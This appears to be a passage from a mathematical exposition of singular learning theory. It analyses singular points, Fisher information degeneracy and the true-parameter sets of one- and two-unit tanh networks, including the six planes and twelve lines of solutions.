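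If r is smaller than c and the list is not complete, the test decides nothing. This is what happened with b² = 0, where the missing function is b. For y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ the gap is harder to see, because every polynomial that is zero on the real curve is a multiple of this one. The missing function is not a polynomial. Diesse finds it by factorising with power series:

y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ = −(x² − y(1 + √(1 + y)))·(x² − y(1 − √(1 + y))).

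The second factor is close to x² + y²/2 and is positive at every real point near the origin except the origin. The first factor is zero on the curve, and its gradient at the origin is (0, −2). With the first factor on the list, the rank is 1 and the test gives the right answer. For complex solution sets, a list that generates every polynomial vanishing on the set is also complete in the wider sense, so this problem occurs only over the real numbers.

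The comparison must also use the codimension at the point itself. Another of Diesse's examples is the pair of equations (z − 1)xy = 0 and z(z − 1) = 0, whose solutions are the x-axis, the y-axis and the plane z = 1. At the origin, where the two axes cross, the Jacobian matrix has rank 1. The set's overall codimension is also 1, because the set contains the plane, so comparing the rank with the overall codimension would miss the crossing. Near the origin, the set is one-dimensional and has codimension 2, so the rank is too small.

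A list that is complete at one point can also be incomplete at nearby points. Lebl calls it a common misconception that the singular points are those where the derivatives of all functions that vanish on the set are zero. His counterexample is a surface in three-dimensional space whose only singular point is the origin. The surface contains a line through the origin along which every analytic function that is defined near the origin and zero on the surface has zero gradient. A list that is complete at the origin is therefore incomplete at other points of the line, however close.

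The network examples have none of these defects. If an analytic function is zero on both axes, every term of its Taylor series at the origin contains both a and b, so the function is ab times another analytic function. With the hidden bias, a function that is zero on the plane has the form a·h. If it is also zero on the line, every term of h contains b or c, so the function is a combination of ab and ac. The lists are also complete at the other points, so the Jacobian test is conclusive at every true parameter of both models. The single equation K = 0 describes the same sets but is not complete, because the gradient of K is zero at every true parameter.

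## Singular points of the set and degenerate Fisher information

With the zero function as its target, a single tanh unit has exactly one singular true parameter, the origin, where the two lines of W₀ cross. Yet much of the literature calls the whole cross singular, and the network too. The word has four meanings here:

- a singular point of W₀, near which the set is not a smooth submanifold;
- a singular matrix, which is a square matrix without an inverse (here the Fisher information matrix);
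- a singularity of the function K, which is a point where K and its gradient are both zero, and so a critical point of K;
- a singular statistical model, which is a whole family of distributions that breaks the classical assumptions.

All four apply at the origin of the cross, but elsewhere some apply without the others. To keep them separate, we call a matrix "non-invertible" or "degenerate" rather than "singular" below, and use "singular point" only for a point of W₀.

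### The Fisher matrix of one unit

The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the model's distribution changes as the weights move. Its entry for the weights w_i and w_j is the average of (∂log p/∂w_i)(∂log p/∂w_j) over data that the model itself generates with weights w. For normal noise with variance 1, ∂log p/∂w_i is (y − f)·∂f/∂w_i. If the model generates the data, y − f is just the noise, whose square averages to 1, so

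I_ij(w) = E[(∂f/∂w_i)(∂f/∂w_j)].

For f(x) = a tanh(bx), the two derivatives are

∂f/∂a = tanh(bx) and ∂f/∂b = ax(1 − tanh²(bx)).

At (a, 0), the derivatives of the network's output with respect to a and b are 0 and ax. The mean of x² is 1/3, so the Fisher information matrix is diag(0, a²/3). At (0, b) with b nonzero, the derivatives are tanh(bx) and 0, so the matrix is diag(1 − tanh(b)/b, 0). At the origin, both derivatives are zero, so the matrix is zero. The matrix is therefore non-invertible along both axes.

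The Fisher information matrix is non-invertible exactly when ab = 0. Its quadratic form at a vector (c₁, c₂) is E[(c₁∂f/∂a + c₂∂f/∂b)²], so the matrix is non-invertible only if one derivative is zero at every input or is a fixed multiple of the other. When a and b are both nonzero, neither derivative is zero at every input, and the ratio of ∂f/∂a to ∂f/∂b is sinh(2bx)/(2ax), which is not constant because its size grows with |x|.

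The Fisher information matrix can be invertible but nearly singular. At (1, 0.1) its eigenvalues are about 0.33 and 10⁻⁸, so reducing the theoretical standard error to 1 in the direction of the smaller eigenvalue would take about 100 million observations.

Amari and colleagues find that the Fisher matrix is degenerate on the corresponding set for a unit with several inputs. They point out that the Cramér–Rao theorem fails there, because its lower bound on the error of an unbiased estimate is the inverse of the Fisher matrix, divided by n, and a degenerate matrix has no inverse. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) extends the inequality to such cases by using the directions in which the matrix is still positive definite. At (a, 0) with a nonzero, this is the b direction.

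### The Hessian of K

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Murfet and colleagues differentiate K = ½E[(f − g)²] twice and get two terms:

∂²K/∂w_i∂w_j = E[(∂f/∂w_i)(∂f/∂w_j)] + E[(f − g)·∂²f/∂w_i∂w_j].

The first term is the Fisher matrix. The second is zero at a true parameter, because f = g there.

For the zero function, we can check this against the exact formula K = ½a²h(b), where h(b) = 1 − tanh(b)/b. The Hessian of K in (a, b) has diagonal entries h(b) and ½a²h″(b), and both off-diagonal entries are ah′(b). Since h(b) = b²/3 − 2b⁴/15 + …, we have h(0) = h′(0) = 0 and h″(0) = 2/3. The Hessian is therefore again diag(0, a²/3) at (a, 0), diag(h(b), 0) at (0, b) and zero at the origin.

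Away from W₀, the two matrices can be very different. At (1, 1) the Fisher matrix has rows (0.238, 0.171) and (0.171, 0.126). With the zero function as target, the Hessian of K there has rows (0.238, 0.342) and (0.342, −0.022). Its determinant is negative, so K curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If the target is tanh(x) instead, (1, 1) is a true parameter and the Hessian there equals the Fisher matrix.

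### Degenerate without a crossing

The Fisher matrix is not invertible on a line of true parameters, with or without a crossing. Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* states this for any set of true parameters of positive dimension.

If the Fisher information matrix at a true parameter is invertible, K grows like a positive definite quadratic form around that point, so the point is isolated in W₀ and hence nonsingular. Every singular point of W₀ therefore has a non-invertible Fisher matrix, but a point with a non-invertible matrix isn't necessarily singular.

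A unit with a bias gives an example where W₀ has no singular points. Take the model a tanh(bx + c) and the constant target tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462. The true parameters are the points with b = 0 and a tanh(c) = 0.462. They form two separate smooth curves, one with a and c positive and one with both negative. Along these curves ∂f/∂a and ∂f/∂c are both constant in x, so one is a multiple of the other and the Fisher information matrix is non-invertible at every true parameter. Murfet and colleagues call such a case "minimally singular", although W₀ is a smooth manifold.

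The matrix can also be degenerate when there is only one true parameter. If we set both weights of the original unit to t, the model is t·tanh(tx), which is the zero function only at t = 0. Its derivative with respect to t is zero there, so the Fisher information is zero, and K grows like t⁴/6. In the terms of *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026), a non-invertible matrix means that the map from parameters to distributions is not an immersion, because its derivative sends some nonzero direction to zero. The function may still change at second order in that direction, as it does here.

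The rank of the Fisher matrix can reveal a crossing. W₀ is the set of common solutions of the equations f(x, w) = g(x), one for each input x. The Fisher matrix has the same rank as the Jacobian matrix of these equations, so comparing its rank with the codimension of W₀ is the Jacobian test. The rank is 1 on the arms of the cross, which equals the codimension, and falls to 0 at the origin.

The rank of the Fisher matrix does not always fall to zero at a crossing. In *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, Yamada and Watanabe (2011) add a quadratic term to the unit, giving the model ax² + b tanh(cx). For the zero function, W₀ consists of two lines of codimension 2 in three-dimensional space, given by a = 0 and bc = 0. With uniform inputs, the Fisher matrix at (0, b, 0) for b ≠ 0 is diag(1/5, 0, b²/3), which has rank 2. At the origin, where the lines cross, it is diag(1/5, 0, 0),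 which has rank 1. In a network with two tanh units, however, the rank is below the codimension even at some smooth points.

### Why the Jacobian test must not be run on K

The functions ab and a²b² are both zero exactly on the cross. The gradient of ab is zero only at the origin, but the gradient of a²b², which is (2ab², 2a²b), is zero at every point of the cross.

K behaves like a²b², and each of its zeros is a minimum, so its gradient is zero everywhere on the cross. The Jacobian test on K alone would therefore give rank 0 there and wrongly classify every point as singular. We apply the test to the network's outputs instead. One input is enough here, because the gradient of f(1) = a tanh(b) is (tanh(b), a(1 − tanh²(b))), which is zero only at the origin.

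This problem came up in the comments on Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (2023), a forum post that introduces Watanabe's theory. Leon Lang noted that pictures of singularities usually show curves that cross, and asked whether a smooth curve of minima also consists of singularities. Carroll replied that it does, because "singularities" refers to singularities of K. By that convention, even the single best parameter of a regular model is a singularity. Another commenter compared xy with x²y² to show that a function's zeros do not determine its singularities.

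According to Carroll's post, K also cannot be approximated by a quadratic form near the true parameters of a model with a degenerate Fisher information matrix. For one tanh unit, this is true only at the origin. Near (3, 0), K is quadratic in the coordinates a and s = ab√(K₀/2), because it equals s² exactly. Here K₀ is the positive function of b from the factorisation K = ½a²b²K₀.

### Redundant units in larger networks

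Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, gives the exact condition for networks with any number of hidden units, and published the full proof in 1996. His units use the logistic function s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), with biases on the hidden and output units, and the inputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere. The Fisher matrix is then non-invertible if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

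- all the input weights of some hidden unit are zero;
- all the output weights of some hidden unit are zero;
- two hidden units have the same input weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

In each case the network has a unit that one could remove or merge with another without changing the function.

Each condition makes the matrix non-invertible. A unit whose input weights are zero produces a constant, so changing its output weight has the same effect as changing the output bias. If a unit's output weights are zero, changing its input weights has no effect. If two units are identical, raising the output weight of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount leaves the network's output unchanged. If they are opposite, raising both output weights by the same amount adds only a constant, since s(−t) = 1 − s(t), and lowering the output bias cancels it.

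For the converse, Fukumizu has to show that the derivatives of the output are linearly independent when no unit is redundant. He extends them to complex inputs, where they have poles (points at which they become infinite). Take one tanh unit without a bias and with b nonzero. At z = iπ/(2b), tanh(bz) has a simple pole and grows like 1/distance, while z(1 − tanh²(bz)) has a double pole and grows like 1/distance². If a linear combination of the two is zero everywhere, the coefficient of the second must be zero, because the first can't cancel its double pole. The coefficient of the first must then be zero too.

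The result also holds for tanh networks because, as Bioli and colleagues note, an invertible linear change of the weights turns a logistic network into a tanh network and preserves redundancy. It holds for bounded inputs too, since a linear relation between analytic functions that holds on an interval holds everywhere. For ReLU networks, however, Murfet and colleagues find that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weights.

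Fukumizu wanted the theorem because his method for choosing informative training inputs uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix. To keep the matrix invertible, he added a procedure that removes nearly redundant units during training. In one experiment, he trained a network with three hidden units on a target that needs only one, so the matrix was non-invertible at the true parameters. With the procedure, his method learned the target better than training on randomly drawn inputs did.

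### Singular models

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter, and singular otherwise. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) uses essentially the same definition.

A model is singular if its Fisher information matrix fails to be invertible at even one point. Bioli and colleagues note that weights with a redundant unit form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely have an invertible matrix. The tanh network is still a singular model. Whether a model is singular also depends on which weights we allow. If a and b must lie between ½ and 2, the one-unit network is regular. If we allow all weights with ab ≠ 0, the matrix is still always invertible,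 but the model is singular because (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same function.

The regular case of classical statistics requires a single true parameter and a positive definite Fisher information matrix there, so it depends on the target as well as the model. Watanabe's 2012 paper calls the true distribution regular for the model in this case and singular for it otherwise, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, uses the same terms. If we allow only weights with b > −½, the target tanh(x) has the single true parameter (1, 1) and is regular for the model, while the zero function is singular for the same model.

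Other authors define these terms differently. Murfet and colleagues call every model that is not regular "strictly singular", while Carroll uses that term only when the Fisher information matrix is degenerate somewhere. In *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I*, "singular" means "possibly singular" and so includes regular models. *Parameterizing and Simulating from Causal Models* (2021) uses the word in a geometric sense. A submodel has a singularity where its set of parameters does not look like ordinary flat space. The paper's example is the cross θ₁θ₂ = 0, which has a singularity at the origin.

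### Whether degeneracy depends on the target

The Fisher matrix is a property of the model at a given parameter, whereas W₀, the set of true parameters, depends on the target. A commenter on Carroll's post explains that the matrix at w describes the case where w itself is the true parameter. So for a fixed target, W₀ generally differs from the set of points where the matrix is degenerate.

When the true function is zero and the network has one hidden unit without a bias, the Fisher information matrix is degenerate exactly on W₀, the cross ab = 0, so the two sets are easy to confuse. They differ once the hidden unit has a bias c. The matrix is then degenerate on the planes a = 0 and b = 0, while W₀ consists of the plane a = 0 and the line b = c = 0.

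The formula that Murfet and colleagues give for the Fisher matrix may add to the confusion, since it averages over the true distribution instead of the model's. Taken literally, it replaces the noise by y − f = g − f + ε, whose mean square at a given x is 1 + (f − g)². The entries become

E[(1 + (f − g)²)(∂f/∂w_i)(∂f/∂w_j)],

which do depend on the target. But the extra factor is always positive, so a combination of derivatives has mean square zero under this formula exactly when it does under the usual one. The matrix is non-invertible at the same points whatever the target, and at a true parameter the factor is 1 and the two formulas agree.

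The table compares two targets for the unit without a bias. All weights are allowed, so the model is singular in every row. For the target tanh(x), the origin is a critical point of K but not a true parameter. Both derivatives of f are zero at the origin, so the gradient of K is zero there for any target. For tanh(x), however, K is about 0.119 at the origin, which is a saddle point.

| Target | (a, b) | True parameter | Singular point of W₀ | Fisher matrix | Critical point of K |
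|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | (3, 0) | yes | no | non-invertible | yes |
| zero | (0, 3) | yes | no | non-invertible | yes |
| zero | (0, 0) | yes | yes | non-invertible | yes |
| zero | (1, 1) | no | no | invertible | no |
| tanh(x) | (1, 1) | yes | no | invertible | yes |
| tanh(x) | (3, 0) | no | no | non-invertible | no |
| tanh(x) | (0, 0) | no | no | non-invertible | yes |

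## Two tanh units and the zero function

Adding a second tanh unit gives the network f(x) = a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x), which can also output zero when the two units cancel each other. The weight space is now four-dimensional, with points (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). When the target is the zero function, W₀ consists of six planes through the origin.

### From infinitely many equations to two

Adding the power series of the two units gives

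f(x) = g₀x − (g₁/3)x³ + (2g₂/15)x⁵ − …, where gₖ = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + a₂b₂^(2k+1).

For any given weights, this series converges when x is close enough to 0. This is enough because a tanh network that is zero on a small interval is zero everywhere. Washino and Takahashi write the coefficients of tanh in terms of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, B₆, …. Since none of these numbers is zero, f is the zero function exactly when gₖ = 0 for every k.

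The first equation makes the network's slope at x = 0 vanish, but this alone does not make the network zero everywhere. The weights (1, 2, −2, 1) satisfy the equation but give tanh(2x) − 2tanh(x), which is about −0.559 at x = 1. For these weights, g₁ = 6. With linear units, σ(z) = z, the first equation would be the only one, and W₀ would be the three-dimensional set a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0.

For tanh units, the first two equations imply all the others. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that

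g₂ = (b₁² + b₂²)g₁ − b₁²b₂²g₀,

so g₂ is zero wherever g₀ and g₁ are. The same identity holds further along the list:

gₖ₊₁ = (b₁² + b₂²)gₖ − b₁²b₂²gₖ₋₁.

Each gₖ is therefore a combination of g₀ and g₁ with polynomial coefficients. For example, g₃ = (b₁⁴ + b₁²b₂² + b₂⁴)g₁ − b₁²b₂²(b₁² + b₂²)g₀.

Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that finitely many of the equations are enough. An ideal is a set of polynomials that contains the sum of any two members and the product of any member with any polynomial. The theorem states that every ideal of polynomials in finitely many variables has a finite list of generators. If Iₖ is the ideal that g₀, …, gₖ generate, then the sequence I₀, I₁, I₂, … can therefore grow only finitely many times, though the theorem does not determine when the growth stops.

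Washino and Takahashi used computer algebra to compute Gröbner bases, which are lists of generators that let one test by division whether a polynomial belongs to an ideal. They found that g₂ and g₃ add nothing to the ideal of g₀ and g₁, and used a recurrence slightly longer than the one above to show the same for the remaining polynomials. For three units the direct computation did not finish, so they used the two-unit result to simplify it and found that three equations are enough.

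*Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) states that at most H equations are needed for H units and a zero target. This is because b₁², …, b_H² are the roots of a polynomial of degree H, whose coefficients give a recurrence for each gₖ in terms of the previous H.

### Six planes

It remains to solve g₀ = 0 and g₁ = 0, the two equations in Watanabe's worked example. Multiplying the first by b₁² and subtracting the second eliminates a₁:

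b₁²g₀ − g₁ = a₂b₂(b₁² − b₂²).

The right-hand side must be zero, so at least one of four things is true.

- If a₂ = 0, then g₀ = 0 becomes a₁b₁ = 0, so a₁ = 0 or b₁ = 0.
- If b₂ = 0, then again a₁b₁ = 0, so a₁ = 0 or b₁ = 0.
- If b₁ = b₂, then (a₁ + a₂)b₁ = 0, so a₁ = −a₂ or both input weights are zero.
- If b₁ = −b₂, then (a₁ − a₂)b₁ = 0, so a₁ = a₂ or both input weights are zero.

The plane b₁ = b₂ = 0 appears three times in this list and every other plane appears once, so the list contains six different planes. Two weights are free on each plane.

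| Plane | Equations | How the output becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ = a₂ = 0 | Both units may respond, but both output weights are zero |
| B | b₁ = b₂ = 0 | Neither unit responds to the input |
| M₁ | a₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 | Unit 1 has no output weight and unit 2 does not respond |
| M₂ | b₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 | Unit 1 does not respond and unit 2 has no output weight |
| C₊ | b₁ = b₂, a₁ = −a₂ | Equal responses cancel because the output weights are opposite |
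| C₋ | b₁ = −b₂, a₁ = a₂ | Opposite responses cancel because the output weights are equal |

A unit is idle if its output weight or its input weight is zero. Both units are idle on the planes A, B, M₁ and M₂. There are four such planes because each unit can be idle in two ways. Their union is the set where a₁b₁ = 0 and a₂b₂ = 0, which is the product of two crosses, one for each unit. On C₊ and C₋, neither unit needs to be idle. Flipping the signs of both weights of unit 2 leaves the function unchanged and swaps C₊ with C₋. Exchanging the two units swaps M₁ with M₂.

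One point on each plane is enough to check the signs. The table shows each unit's output weight times its response at x = ½, where an input weight of 2 gives tanh(1) ≈ 0.762.

| Plane | Weights (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2, 0, 4) | 0 × 0.762 | 0 × 0.964 | 0 |
| B | (3, 0, 5, 0) | 3 × 0 | 5 × 0 | 0 |
| M₁ | (0, 2, 5, 0) | 0 × 0.762 | 5 × 0 | 0 |
| M₂ | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 3 × 0 | 0 × 0.762 | 0 |
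| C₊ | (3, 2, −3, 2) | 3 × 0.762 | −3 × 0.762 | 0 |
| C₋ | (3, 2, 3, −2) | 3 × 0.762 | 3 × (−0.762) | 0 |

The cancellation on C₊ and C₋ works at every other input too, since the two responses are equal or opposite for every x.

### Why every branch is a plane

For fixed input weights, the equations g₀ = 0 and g₁ = 0 are linear in the output weights. In matrix form, the row vector (a₁, a₂) times the matrix with rows (b₁, b₁³) and (b₂, b₂³) equals zero. The matrix is a variant of a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row lists the powers of a number, and its determinant is b₁b₂(b₂² − b₁²).

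For most input weights the determinant is nonzero and the only solution is a₁ = a₂ = 0. This solution traces out the plane A as the input weights vary. The determinant is zero on the four lines b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0, b₁ = b₂ and b₁ = −b₂. At each point of these lines except the origin, the matrix has rank 1 and the output weights have a line of solutions, so the four lines give the two-dimensional branches M₂, M₁, C₊ and C₋, respectively. At b₁ = b₂ = 0 the matrix is zero and both output weights are free, which gives the plane B.

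Bioli and colleagues provide an independent check that there is no seventh branch. They prove that tanh units are linearly independent if their input weights are nonzero and no two are equal or opposite. A combination of two such units is then zero only if both output weights are zero. The conditions on the input weights exclude only the four lines just listed. They also match the conditions of Sussmann, which Farrugia-Roberts turns into an algorithm that removes redundant units one at a time. At (3, 2, −3, 2), the algorithm removes the first unit by adding its output weight to the second's. The sum is zero, so the second unit can be removed too.

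The set depends on tanh only through the powers that occur in its series. Kurumadani lists activation functions by these powers, and sin and arctan have the same ones as tanh, so they give the same six planes. The function eᶻ − 1 and the swish function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) also have a z² term, so their first two equations are a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁² + a₂b₂² = 0. Units with opposite input weights then no longer cancel, so the plane C₋ is missing.

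### Eight lines of singular points

Six planes form 15 pairs. Two planes through the origin of a four-dimensional space usually meet only at the origin, but here many pairs share a line. In the table, t is any real number.

| | B | M₁ | M₂ | C₊ | C₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | origin | (0, t, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, t) | (0, t, 0, t) | (0, t, 0, −t) |
| B | | (0, 0, t, 0) | (t, 0, 0, 0) | (t, 0, −t, 0) | (t, 0, t, 0) |
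| M₁ | | | origin | origin | origin |
| M₂ | | | | origin | origin |
| C₊ | | | | | origin |

Eight pairs of planes meet in a line, and the other seven meet only at the origin. Four of the lines lie in A and are the coordinate axes and diagonals of the (b₁, b₂)-plane. The other four lie in B and are the coordinate axes and diagonals of the (a₁, a₂)-plane. Each of the planes M₁, M₂, C₊ and C₋ contains one line from A and one from B.

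The eight lines are all different, so exactly two planes meet at each of their points apart from the origin. These points are singular by the argument from velocities. Take (0, 2, 0, 2), where A and C₊ cross. A path in C₊ can leave this point with velocity (1, 0, −1, 0), and a path in A can leave it with velocity (0, 1, 0, −1). Near the point, W₀ contains nothing but these two planes, so every possible velocity lies along one of them. The sum, (1, 1, −1, −1), lies along neither. If we follow it anyway, the network at time t is

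t·(tanh((2 + t)x) − tanh((2 − t)x)) ≈ 2t²x(1 − tanh²(2x)),

which is not zero. The output weights have started to grow while the input weights are moving apart, so the units no longer cancel.

The origin is singular too, since all six planes meet there. Every other point of W₀ lies on only one plane and is nonsingular, so the singular set is exactly the union of the eight lines.

Most of these singular points have some nonzero weights. At (0, 2, 0, 2), for example, both units respond to the input. With one unit, the only singular point was the origin, and removing it split W₀ into four pieces. With two units, W₀ stays connected when we remove the origin. For example, we can go from (3, 2, −3, 2) on C₊ to (0, 2, 5, 0) on M₁ without changing the function. We shrink both output weights to zero together, then reduce b₂ to zero, and finally raise a₂ to 5. The first step ends on the plane A, the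 second stays in it, and the third leaves it along M₁.

Two straight segments that meet at the origin connect any two points of W₀, because each of the six planes contains the segment from any of its points to the origin.

### The Jacobian test on g₀ and g₁

In the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂), the gradients of g₀ and g₁ are

(b₁, a₁, b₂, a₂) and (b₁³, 3a₁b₁², b₂³, 3a₂b₂²).

All six planes have codimension 2, so by the Jacobian test any point where these two rows are independent is nonsingular. On each plane, the rows are independent exactly when one particular 2 × 2 determinant taken from them is nonzero.

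| Plane | Columns used | Determinant | Where the rank is below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁, a₂ | b₁b₂(b₂² − b₁²) | on the four crossing lines in A |
| M₁ | a₁, b₂ | −a₂b₁³ | on its two crossing lines |
| M₂ | b₁, a₂ | a₁b₂³ | on its two crossing lines |
| C₊ and C₋ | a₁, b₁ | 2a₁b₁³ | on the two crossing lines in each |
| B | b₁, b₂ | 0 | everywhere |

On A, the determinant is the earlier Vandermonde determinant. Kurumadani obtains the corresponding product for three units, b₁b₂b₃(b₁² − b₂²)(b₂² − b₃²)(b₃² − b₁²). This product is zero when a unit has a zero input weight or when two units have equal or opposite input weights.

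On five of the planes, the rank is 2 at the nonsingular points and falls only where another plane crosses. On the plane B, the gradients are (0, a₁, 0, a₂) and (0, 0, 0, 0), so the rank is 1 everywhere except the origin, where it is 0. For example, no other plane passes near (3, 0, 5, 0), so W₀ is flat there, but the rank is still 1 instead of 2.

Adding more equations does not raise the rank. For k ≥ 1, every term of gₖ contains an input weight to at least the third power, so the gradient of gₖ is zero on all of B. The Fisher information matrix therefore has rank 1 as well. Its entry for bᵢ and bⱼ is aᵢaⱼ/3, and all its other entries are zero. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is (a₁² + a₂²)/3, which is about 11.3 at (3, 0, 5, 0).

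Three of the four eigenvalues are thus zero, although W₀ has only two dimensions at this point. Two of the degenerate directions lie in the plane B, where changing a₁ and a₂ leaves the function at zero. The third is (0, 5, 0, −3), along which the input weights change but a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ stays zero. The function changes along this direction, but only at third order and higher.

### A plane that counts three times

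For small input weights, both tanh units are almost linear. Unit 1 contributes a slope of a₁b₁ and unit 2 a slope of a₂b₂. If these cancel, only the much smaller cubic terms are left.

To make this exact, take a point of B with a₁ nonzero and use the total slope u = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ as a coordinate in place of b₁. This is a valid change of coordinates, because b₁ = (u − a₂b₂)/a₁. The first equation, g₀ = 0, is now u = 0. Substituting b₁ = −a₂b₂/a₁ into the second gives

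g₁ = a₁(−a₂b₂/a₁)³ + a₂b₂³ = a₂b₂³(a₁² − a₂²)/a₁².

Near such a point, W₀ is therefore the set where

u = 0 and a₂b₂³(a₁² − a₂²) = 0.

The factor a₂ gives the plane M₂, and a₁² − a₂² gives C₊ and C₋. If none of these planes passes through the point, then a₂ and a₁² − a₂² are nonzero, and the second equation reduces to b₂³ = 0, which has b₂ = 0 as a triple root. The two equations therefore define the plane B with multiplicity three. The derivative of b₂³ is zero where b₂ is zero, so a row of the Jacobian matrix is zero there. If a₁ is zero and a₂ is not, the same calculation works with the two units exchanged and M₁ in place of M₂.

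The triple root is also why B appeared three times when we solved the equations, once from each of the factors b₂, b₁ − b₂ and b₁ + b₂. Bézout's theorem confirms this count. If two homogeneous equations have no common factor, the number of solution planes, counted with multiplicity, equals the product of the degrees. Here g₀ has degree 2 and g₁ has degree 4, so the total is 8. The five planes on which the rank reaches 2 count once each, which leaves three for B.

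K depends strongly on whether the slopes cancel. Starting from (3, 0, 5, 0), changing the input weights to b₁ = 0.06 and b₂ = 0.1 makes the slopes add up and raises K to about 0.077. Changing them instead to b₁ = 0.1 and b₂ = −0.06, which is equally far from B, makes the slopes cancel, and K rises to only about 0.00000003. Halving both distances reduces the first value to roughly a quarter and the second to roughly a sixty-fourth, because K grows like the square of the distance in the first direction and like its sixth power in the second. The slower growth in the second direction also lowers the learning coefficient on B.

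The shape of W₀ does not show any of this. Exchanging the input weights with the output weights, a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, swaps the six planes in pairs: A with B, M₁ with M₂, and C₊ with C₋. Within W₀, A and B are therefore mirror images, with the same pattern of crossing lines. But the exchange does not preserve the network's function, and it turns g₁ into a different polynomial, a₁³b₁ + a₂³b₂.

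This polynomial is zero on all six planes, so it gives the valid equation for W₀ that the test was missing. Its gradient on B is (0, a₁³, 0, a₂³). The determinant formed from this gradient and the gradient of g₀ is a₁a₂(a₂² − a₁²), which is zero only on the four crossing lines in B. With all three equations, the rank is 2 at every nonsingular point of W₀.

*Smooth connectivity in real algebraic varieties* (2024) recommends replacing the given equations with generators of the real radical, the ideal of all polynomials that vanish on the real solution set. Diesse warns in *On local real algebraic geometry and applications to kinematics* (2019) that computing these generators can be harder than computing the ordinary radical, which is itself often infeasible. For the six planes, the symmetry makes it easy to guess the equation the test needs.

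Adding a₁³b₁ + a₂³b₂ to the list fixes the test for W₀ but does not change the model. The network's output depends on the weights only through the gₖ, and on B their gradients are all multiples of (0, a₁, 0, a₂). The Fisher information matrix on B therefore has rank at most 1 for any choice of inputs.

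## Two tanh units and a one-unit target

If a single unit can compute the target, a network with two units has one more than it needs, but its parameters have less freedom than they had with the zero function. For the target α tanh(βx), with α and β nonzero, W₀ consists of twelve straight lines instead of six planes.

### Three equations

Let gₖ = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + a₂b₂^(2k+1), as before. The power series of the network and the target agree exactly when gₖ = αβ^(2k+1) for every k. The first three of these equations are

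g₀ = αβ, g₁ = αβ³ and g₂ = αβ⁵.

The identity g₂ = (b₁² + b₂²)g₁ − b₁²b₂²g₀ holds for all weights, whatever the target. Putting the three values into it and collecting terms gives

αβ(β² − b₁²)(β² − b₂²) = 0.

So at least one of the two input weights must be β or −β.

All the later equations follow from these three. If b₁² or b₂² equals β², the numbers αβ^(2k+1) satisfy the same recurrence as the gₖ. Each term in this recurrence depends on the two before it, so two sequences that satisfy it and start with the same two terms are equal.

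Two equations would not be enough to guarantee that the network matches the target. For α = 2 and β = 1, the weights (1.6, 2, −0.4, 3) give g₀ = g₁ = 2, as required, but g₂ = −46 instead of 2. At x = 1 this network outputs 1.144, while the target is 1.523.

Washino and Takahashi find the same product by computer algebra. They treat the target as one more unit, with its output weight negated, so their three-unit result applies. For n units and a target that needs m units, the same method gives n + m equations. With two units, that is two equations for the zero function and three for the one-unit target.

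### Twelve lines

Let s and t each stand for 1 or −1, and suppose first that b₁ = sβ. The first two equations become

(sa₁ − α)β + a₂b₂ = 0 and (sa₁ − α)β³ + a₂b₂³ = 0.

Multiplying the first by β² and subtracting the second leaves a₂b₂(β² − b₂²) = 0, which has three kinds of solution.

- If a₂ = 0, then a₁ = sα and b₂ is free.
- If b₂ = 0, then again a₁ = sα, and a₂ is free.
- If b₂ = tβ, then sa₁ + ta₂ = α.

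The case b₂ = tβ is the same with the units exchanged, and it gives the split solutions a second time.

| Points (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) | Lines | How the network computes the target |
|---|---|---|
| (sα, sβ, 0, b₂), b₂ free | 2 | Unit 1 copies the target and unit 2 has no output weight |
| (sα, sβ, a₂, 0), a₂ free | 2 | Unit 1 copies the target and unit 2 does not respond |
| (0, b₁, tα, tβ), b₁ free | 2 | Unit 2 copies the target and unit 1 has no output weight |
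| (a₁, 0, tα, tβ), a₁ free | 2 | Unit 2 copies the target and unit 1 does not respond |
| (a₁, sβ, a₂, tβ), sa₁ + ta₂ = α | 4 | The two units share the target |

On the first eight lines, one unit copies the target, possibly with both signs flipped, and the other is idle. The last four are the split lines. With α = 2 and β = 1, the point (3, 1, −1, 1) lies on one of them, because 3 tanh(x) − tanh(x) = 2 tanh(x). The point (3, 1, 1, −1) lies on another.

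The same list follows more quickly from a theorem in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2024), which says that units with an analytic, non-polynomial activation function are linearly independent if and only if every two of them are. In W₀ the functions tanh(b₁x), tanh(b₂x) and tanh(βx) are dependent, so either one of them is zero or two of them are equal or opposite. Working through those cases gives the twelve lines.

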